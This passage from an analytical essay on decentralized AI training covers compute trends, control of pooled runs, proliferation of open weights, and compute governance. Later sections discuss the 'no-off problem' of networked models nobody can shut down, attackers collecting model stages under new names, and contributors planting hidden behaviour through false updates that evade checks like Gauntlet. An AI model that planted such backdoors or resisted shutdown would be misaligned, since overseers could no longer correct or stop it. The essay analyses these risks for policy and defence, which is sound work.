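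Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the gap. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. Models trained on pooled computing are much further behind. Covenant-72B roughly matched a model that was almost three years old.

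Defenders of pooling can reply that companies publish weights only while it suits them. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before releasing the weights, and could have decided not to release them. Kryś and colleagues write that pooled training would matter more if the usual open-weight developers closed their models. Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls to stay relevant even as training needs less communication, so some of those developers could lose access to advanced chips.

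This is a good reply, but it turns pooling into a form of insurance in case developers stop publishing weights. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so a pool could start from the last good release and post-train it, as Prime Intellect and Nous Research already do. But as closed companies moved on to new base models, the pool would eventually have to pretrain its own.

The loss would hurt Prime Intellect too. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the company's coding program directed more than 2,000 AI agents to rewrite its own software in two weeks. The agents used GLM-5.3, a later model in the Chinese series on which Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3.

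### How much computing could a pool gather?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled pretraining runs used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest runs of all, such as xAI's Grok 4. Pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing 5-fold. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after $t$ years:

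$$4^t = 1000, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 4} \approx 5.0$$

Epoch AI itself estimates five and a half years. By either estimate, pooled runs would catch up around the start of 2031 at the earliest, and only if they kept growing 20-fold a year.

To judge whether they could, Epoch AI looked at two networks that had already gathered a lot of hardware. One was Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which peaked at $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. Over 100 days, that would come to about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly what companies used to train models of GPT-4's generation. The comparison is generous, because it assumes the network could hold its peak the whole time. Kryś and colleagues also warn that protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads, so the count doesn't carry over directly.

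The second comparison is Bitcoin, which pays its participants. Jaghouar and colleagues also use it, noting that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. They suggest that with the right incentives, pooled AI training could exceed any centralized facility.

Ten gigawatts measures electricity, however, and AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines, so Epoch AI compared costs instead. Bitcoin's network had a capacity of about 943 exahashes per second (how fast the machines guess at a mining puzzle), and each exahash per second cost about $30 million to build. The total is $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. That would pay for roughly one gigawatt of AI data center, enough for a training run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

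| Run or network | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| A network like Folding@home at its peak, for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| A network with as much investment as Bitcoin | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch AI concluded from these comparisons that pooled runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that growth at the current rate could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at 20-fold a year a pool would grow by a factor of 50 in 1.3 years and by a factor of 5,000 in 2.8 years. Catching up in five years would require growth by a factor of $20^5$, or 3.2 million. Cheaper and faster chips would supply part of that, but the rest would require far more investment than Bitcoin has attracted. Epoch AI's main conclusion, that pooled training is unlikely to catch up this decade, is therefore better supported than its own text suggests.

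Runs from 2026 support the same conclusion. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues presented in March, used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier. That is growth of a little under fivefold a year, about the same rate as the frontier, which suggests that pooled runs are keeping pace but not catching up. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend. But if the frontier did grow fivefold during 2026, the largest runs now use about 5,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B did.

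Pluralis Research's run was smaller still, at about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, but it came closer to the original idea of ordinary people pooling their machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Most of the 330 contributing nodes were consumer graphics cards on internet connections. The system split the model into seven stages so that each card held only one. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For the same raw computing power, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a conventional cluster of H100 chips, and the model's final loss was close to that of a centralized run.

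Consumer cards can train a small model well, but matching a frontier data center would take up to 11 million nodes like those in Pluralis's network. That network handled about 170,000 tokens per second, or roughly $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. Epoch AI puts a frontier data center at $3 \times 10^{20}$, about 34,000 times more.

In principle, there are enough chips for a pool to match the largest data centers. At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centers each held the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Persuading the owners to lend their chips is difficult. INTELLECT-1 depended on donated chips, and Psyche's contributors are free to leave for better pay. A pool that pays market prices for chips and then gives the model away needs outside funding or something else to sell.

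### Who controls a pooled run?

Pooling most clearly spreads ownership of the chips. Jaghouar and colleagues thank many contributors to INTELLECT-1, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the research firm SemiAnalysis, and many individuals who gave only a username. A contributor who dislikes how a run is going can leave, but a single departure changes little if spare nodes are waiting, as they were for Covenant-72B.

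Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis each chose the training text and model design for their own runs, and contributing a chip did not give anyone a vote on either. Nous Research criticizes closed companies for deciding how a model behaves, but the organizer of a pooled run also decides this unless the contributors have some way to overrule it.

Coordination is more centralized than the startups suggest. Nous Research writes that smart contracts coordinate its runs "with no human intermediary". The contracts do organize the work, but the company chose which models to train. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity orchestrates their cluster, but one program, the Authorizer, admits every node, checks its software and assigns it to a stage of the model. Pluralis also hosts the services that monitor the run and save copies of the model.

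Six startups in the field had raised about $145 million in venture capital by July 2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. Nous Research had raised the most, at $50 million, followed by Gensyn with $43 million, and Prime Intellect and Flower Labs with $20 million each. Venture investors expect a return, which is hard to earn from a model that anyone can download.

Blockchains offer another way to pay contributors. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) says that Gauntlet, Covenant-72B's checking system, also rewards contributors. If a network pays in tokens that carry votes or a share of the income, control goes to whoever accumulates them. The training method doesn't determine whether that will be thousands of contributors or a handful of early investors.

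Pluralis hopes to solve the funding problem by never letting anyone hold the complete model. Each participant has one stage, and a further technique is meant to stop anyone from extracting the rest. The contributors would then own the model together and keep its value within the network. (Since Pluralis's own services saved copies during the first run, the company could presumably have put the whole model together.)

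This design might fund much larger training runs, but it gives up the open weights that the rest of the argument relies on. People outside the network would depend on its owners much as they now depend on a company.

Open weights give outsiders a stronger check. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's weights, intermediate versions, training data and code, so anyone who disagreed with its choices could take an earlier version and train it differently. But this check depends on publishing, which a company that trains in a single building can also do.

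### Does access to a model give people power?

Kryś and colleagues cite two works from 2025 to support the claim that wide access protects people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Laine and Drago compare advanced AI to oil. A government funded mainly by oil doesn't much need its citizens' work or taxes, so it has little reason to serve them. AI that replaces human labor could put people everywhere in that position. Laine and Drago want AI capabilities spread widely so that ordinary people still matter to the economy.

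*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part. If AI takes over people's roles in them, people could lose their influence without anyone seizing it.

The second argument supports pooling less than it seems to, because the process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a monopoly. Competing companies could replace workers with free models as thoroughly as with rented ones, and perhaps sooner, since free models are cheaper. Open models do more to address Quesnelle's worry, because someone who distrusts how one model presents the world can retrain it or switch to another.

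Using a model also takes computing power. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.5 terabytes, which would fill more than 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Consilience 40B was small enough to fit on one such card. Strangers could also share the work of running a large model, but Toth and Oprisa's largest test of this used three internet-connected machines and a model about one-fortieth the size of Kimi.

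Most people will therefore use the best open models through a hosting company. Any company with enough hardware can host them, so no single company can dictate the terms. This is an advantage over a closed model, but the benefit depends on how much computing a user can pay for. The agents that rewrote Prime Intellect's software processed more than 200 billion tokens, as Thomas and colleagues report. At the prices Willison gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that many tokens would cost between $400,000 and $2 million before discounts.

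The largest companies can also adopt the training methods themselves. In ordinary DiLoCo, a slow or broken group of chips can hold up all the others. Google researchers removed this weakness in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each group, called a learner, keeps training without waiting for the rest. A central program collects one part of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready, as long as there are enough of them. It averages their versions and sends the result back while they continue to work. In the average, each learner $m$ has the weight

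$$w_m = \text{tokens}_m \times \frac{\text{tokens}_m}{\text{steps}_m}$$

counted since its last update, so a learner that has processed more text has more influence.

The researchers simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. With a single learner, the cluster spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, even though it could drop broken sections and carry on. With 16 learners, this rose to 86 percent.

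Google has also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard (2026) writes in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the method can "tap any unused compute wherever it sits" and can mix older chips with newer ones. Prime Intellect and Nous Research hoped to use other people's idle hardware this way, but Google already owns a great deal of hardware.

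A company with enough money may not need to reduce communication. Epoch AI worked out how to spread its ten-gigawatt cluster over 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would exchange full gradients after every batch, about every five seconds, and each exchange would take around 220 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the construction cost, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. That run would use 100 times as much computing as Grok 4 and about 100,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power for them.

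Low-communication training makes it possible for computing pools to train large models, but it also lets the largest companies put their chips in more places. It doesn't change how many chips each side has, so Kryś and colleagues expect the companies to stay ahead.

They see one possible advantage for pools, which is access to private data. Owners of conversations or car sensor records who would never hand their data to an AI company might train on it locally and share only the updates. But the methods for catching cheats, Gauntlet and Nous Research's duplicate check, don't work if only the owner can see the data.

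## Objections about safety and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Decentralized training that produced models as capable as the best closed ones would spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Critics also worry that nobody could shut such a model down, that regulators could lose track of who is training what, and that a hostile contributor could corrupt the model.

### Published weights and misuse

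Proliferation means the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, describes the problem in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw a model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, because anyone can keep a copy and run it unobserved. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much, because people who have the weights can often undo that training.

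*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments that wanted to contain a dangerous published model would therefore have to monitor small clusters everywhere. A developer also could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a model, because ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines.

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence of how soon dangerous capabilities reach open-weight models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places it between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from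 only a few tests, but AISI's separate tests gave a similar result. Two open-weight models from 2026 were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

These models can already do harm. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

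It is less clear how much damage has followed. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that if the model's weights had leaked, cyberattacks would have increased without reaching a new level of danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and that little had visibly changed a month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws then emerged in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it. Mythos Preview also scored 165 on Epoch AI's index, five points above GLM-5.3, which weakens the comparison, and a month is a short time in which to look for harm.

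Nous Research trains its models to refuse less. It calls Hermes 4.3 "neutrally-aligned" and wants the model to follow its user's values instead of a company's. To measure this, it built RefusalBench, which Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B* describes as a test of whether a model will help where other models commonly refuse. Nous Research reports that Hermes 4.3 scored higher than all popular open and closed models, a result that someone worried about proliferation would count against it.

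Defenders can reply that models should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the harm a new model makes possible beyond what existing ones already allow. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized training this way, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defenses keep up. By this measure, pooled pretraining adds almost no risk today. A person planning a cyberattack has no reason to use Covenant-72B when GLM-5.3 is available. Hermes 4.3 also adds little risk, because GLM-5.2 was just as willing to help with the tasks SaferAI set. Nous Research also trained a version of Hermes 4.3 without the pool, so the lack of refusals doesn't depend on decentralized training.

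This reply works only as long as other developers publish better models. Pooling is meant to insure against their stopping. If they did stop and a pool caught up with the frontier, its model would be the only open one at that level, so both its benefit and its marginal risk would be large.

### Shutting down a model that nobody runs

A company can stop its model by turning off the servers, and a government can order it to do so. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) asks what would happen if no company could shut a model down. Long works at Pluralis Research, so this warning comes from a supporter of decentralized training.

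In Long's scenario, the model is spread over many owners' machines and keeps running as long as the machines still online can hold all of it. To stop it, the participants would have to withdraw at nearly the same time, and nobody could order them to. If the model earned them money, they would have a reason to stay, and newcomers would have a reason to replace anyone who left. He calls this the no-off problem and considers it the greatest long-term risk of his approach.

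Ordinary open weights pose a milder version of the problem. Kryś and colleagues note that running a large model for many users takes specialized chips, mostly in data centers that governments can find. A peer-to-peer network that both trained and ran the model might leave governments no such place to intervene. Petals, an early volunteer network that Long mentions, ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens per second, which is fast enough for a conversation but far too slow for large-scale work.

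Someone could have stopped most pooled runs so far at a central point, such as Prime Intellect's own cluster for INTELLECT-2 or Cloudflare's storage for Covenant-72B. Psyche's blockchain coordinator would be harder to stop. Removing these central points would make a network harder to capture, as Prime Intellect's researchers want, but it would also remove the means of shutting it down.

Long describes a possible way to stop a dangerous training run. If a network checks only some of its contributors' work, outsiders could join the run and spoil it with bad updates, though they might lose any deposits they made. Better checks would block honest attempts to stop a run as well as malicious ones. The method also works only during training, because outsiders can't submit updates once the model is finished.

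### Pluralis's model that nobody can download

Pluralis plans never to let anyone hold the whole model. This is meant to fund training, but it is also Long's answer to proliferation. No one could strip out the model's safeguards alone, because changes would need the network's agreement.

Splitting the model into stages and giving each node one of them is not enough. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to prevent this by changing the stages regularly so that pieces from different times don't fit together. Let $V$ be the last table of weights in one stage and $U$ the first in the next. The two nodes pick a random invertible matrix $A$ and update their weights:

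$$V \leftarrow VA, \qquad U \leftarrow A^{-1}U$$

The model's output stays the same because $VA\,A^{-1}U = VU$. But an old copy of $V$ no longer works with the new $U$, and the nodes throw $A$ away.

Suppose the attacker controls a share $p$ of the nodes, the network keeps $c$ copies of each of $S$ stages, and $n$ rounds of changes go by. The attacker's chance of collecting a working model is then roughly

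$$(pcn)^S \;\text{ without the changes}, \qquad (n-2)(3pc)^S \;\text{ with them.}$$

With the changes, an attacker who waits twice as long only doubles the chance of getting the whole set of stages, rather than the chance of getting each stage.

In tests on two small models, 10,000 rounds of changes had almost no effect on the output. Long and colleagues also joined mismatched pieces and tried to repair the result by further training, which took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train from scratch. They simulated all of this on a single machine.

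The design has a weakness that the paper discusses only briefly. The product $pc$ is the average number of the attacker's nodes in each stage, so the formula implies safety only when the attacker has far fewer nodes than the model has stages. An attacker with more nodes could hold every stage at once, and changing the stages would not help. Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model, for example, had seven stages. Fourteen randomly placed nodes, only about 4 percent of the 330 that contributed to that run, would cover all seven stages more than a third of the time. Using more stages would help, as would limiting each participant to one stage, but the limit would work only if the network could recognize participants who used several names.

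Even if giving up open weights worked, it would be a retreat from Pluralis's original goal. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) described that goal as an "open, uncensored" and publicly owned competitor to the large AI companies. With the later design, only the code and training data could be open.

The design would also make the no-off problem worse. Long and colleagues warn that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which could help people host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and publish the results. But monitoring wouldn't let anyone examine the weights when something goes wrong, as a closed company can with its own model.

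### Laws that count computing

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers needed to train and run it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments find this attractive. Large training runs use enough power to be noticeable, governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and computing is easier to measure than data or ideas. Decentralized training mainly weakens the first reason.

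The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP.

| Run or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, the largest pooled run | 4.8 × 10²³ |
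| Consilience 40B, if completed as planned | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B's training compute was about one-twentieth of the EU threshold and one two-hundredth of California's. If the compute used in decentralized training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach the EU threshold in early 2028.

Fixed compute thresholds also become less effective over time even without pooling. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the compute needed to match a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP today would take between nine months and three years to fall to the amount used to train Covenant-72B.

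Public pools are fairly easy to regulate in one respect, because they have to advertise for contributors and usually publish the size of the model and the amount of training text, from which anyone can calculate the training compute. Ansari notes that the EU, UK and former US reporting rules all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

Secret training runs are a greater concern. Rahman warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that developers could use distributed training to avoid rules written for large data centers, so regulators need ways to detect it. Rahman suggests measures such as chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protections, and limits on clusters' computing power and memory. Barnett would also require new chips to report their location.

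Some of these tools are much closer to use than others. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who rents large numbers of chips. According to Ansari, programs that recognize AI training from its use of power and network capacity have reached 95 percent accuracy with cooperative customers but do worse when training is spread over several providers. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

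Whistleblowing doesn't require new hardware. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that a whistleblower office could make other AI rules more effective by uncovering violations, if it can attract and process tips. An international program could also deter countries from secretly breaking an agreement.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think the fears are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they say that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could monitor those companies. This is convincing for large companies that train across their own data centers, but less so for a pool of computers with hundreds of owners. The article also warns that reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, could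 make monitoring harder.

The better answer for pools, from Kryś and colleagues, is that training still takes just as many chips, so export controls remain effective. They also suggest looking at chip memory and the equipment that connects chips within a server.

Barnett would go much further. He describes a possible international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computing and restrict research that makes distributed training more effective. He says that work such as the Covenant-72B paper and Google's research on DiLoCo could erode governments' control. Such an agreement could outlaw much of what Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis do.

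### Sabotage by contributors

A contributor could also damage a shared model on purpose. Long's 2024 survey covers research on this problem, starting with a proof that a simple average of updates cannot withstand even one hostile contributor. A false update can be any size, so one contributor could move the average anywhere.

Researchers have proposed replacing the average with rules that ignore or shrink unusual updates. Some of these rules have been proven to let training settle on a stable result, but that result can still be poor, and Long reports that attackers in experiments still made models almost useless. One method for networks without a central server has a guarantee that holds only if at most about 9 percent of nodes are hostile. That would be one node in a run like Covenant-72B, which combined about 17 contributions at a time. Long adds that such methods don't carry over to training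 that splits a model into stages, as Pluralis does.

Sabotage is harder to catch when it leaves a model's general performance intact. For example, an attacker could make the model misbehave only in particular situations, which Covenant-72B's checking system, Gauntlet, could miss. Long warns that contributors may change a model's behavior with false updates. Publishing the official training data would not reveal those updates, although Long argues elsewhere in the same paper that decentralized training removes the danger of hidden behavior because the training data and methods are public.

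Another defense is to require contributors to put down a deposit, which they lose if a spot check finds bad work. This can make cheating unprofitable, but a government or rival company that wanted to ruin a model might accept the loss.

Organizers who keep some control have more reliable options. They can admit only contributors they know, repeat suspicious work themselves, and return to a saved copy of the model when something goes wrong. These precautions make a run safer but less permissionless. If they publish the weights, outsiders can also search the finished model for hidden behavior, though they could easily miss behavior that appears only in rare situations.

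### Whether concentration or proliferation is worse

People who support decentralized training often see concentrated control of AI as itself a catastrophic risk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a strong case for this view. Anyone trying to seize a country needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs and obeyed only a few leaders would remove this protection. The danger is greatest if one small group has AI far stronger than anyone else's.

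Long, like Quesnelle, worries about who shapes what people believe, and gives the example of students who learn from AI tutors built on a few models. He adds that smaller countries would have to use models designed elsewhere, under rules their citizens had no part in making.

Critics reply that for some capabilities, a small number of holders is safer. Suppose that each of $n$ people with access to a model has an independent chance $q$ of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

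$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ were one in 100,000 and 100,000 people had access, the chance would be 63 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why critics don't find it reassuring that most users mean well. Barnett adds that developers can't tell in advance which model will be too dangerous to release. A government can lift a restriction it imposed too early, but it can't recall weights that are already public.

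Supporters of decentralized training can answer that a successful coup might be just as hard to reverse. The formula also ignores defense. Wider access raises $n$, but it also lowers $q$ if other people with the same model can stop an attack.

Each side's proposals tend to increase the danger the other side fears. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing from large cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to track but also give a few companies more control over who can train a model. Publishing frontier weights would weaken those companies, but it would also give the same capabilities to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

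Forethought recommends giving several independent institutions access to the strongest systems, so that no one group has sole access. This would guard against a coup without publishing the weights. The risk of a coup is therefore a better reason to share control than to release weights openly.

The right balance probably also depends on the capability. In cybersecurity, a delay of several months before open models catch up gives software developers time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. Lee's Firefox results show that even that delay can be too short if the fixes don't reach users quickly. A delay helps much less with biological weapons, because vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates.
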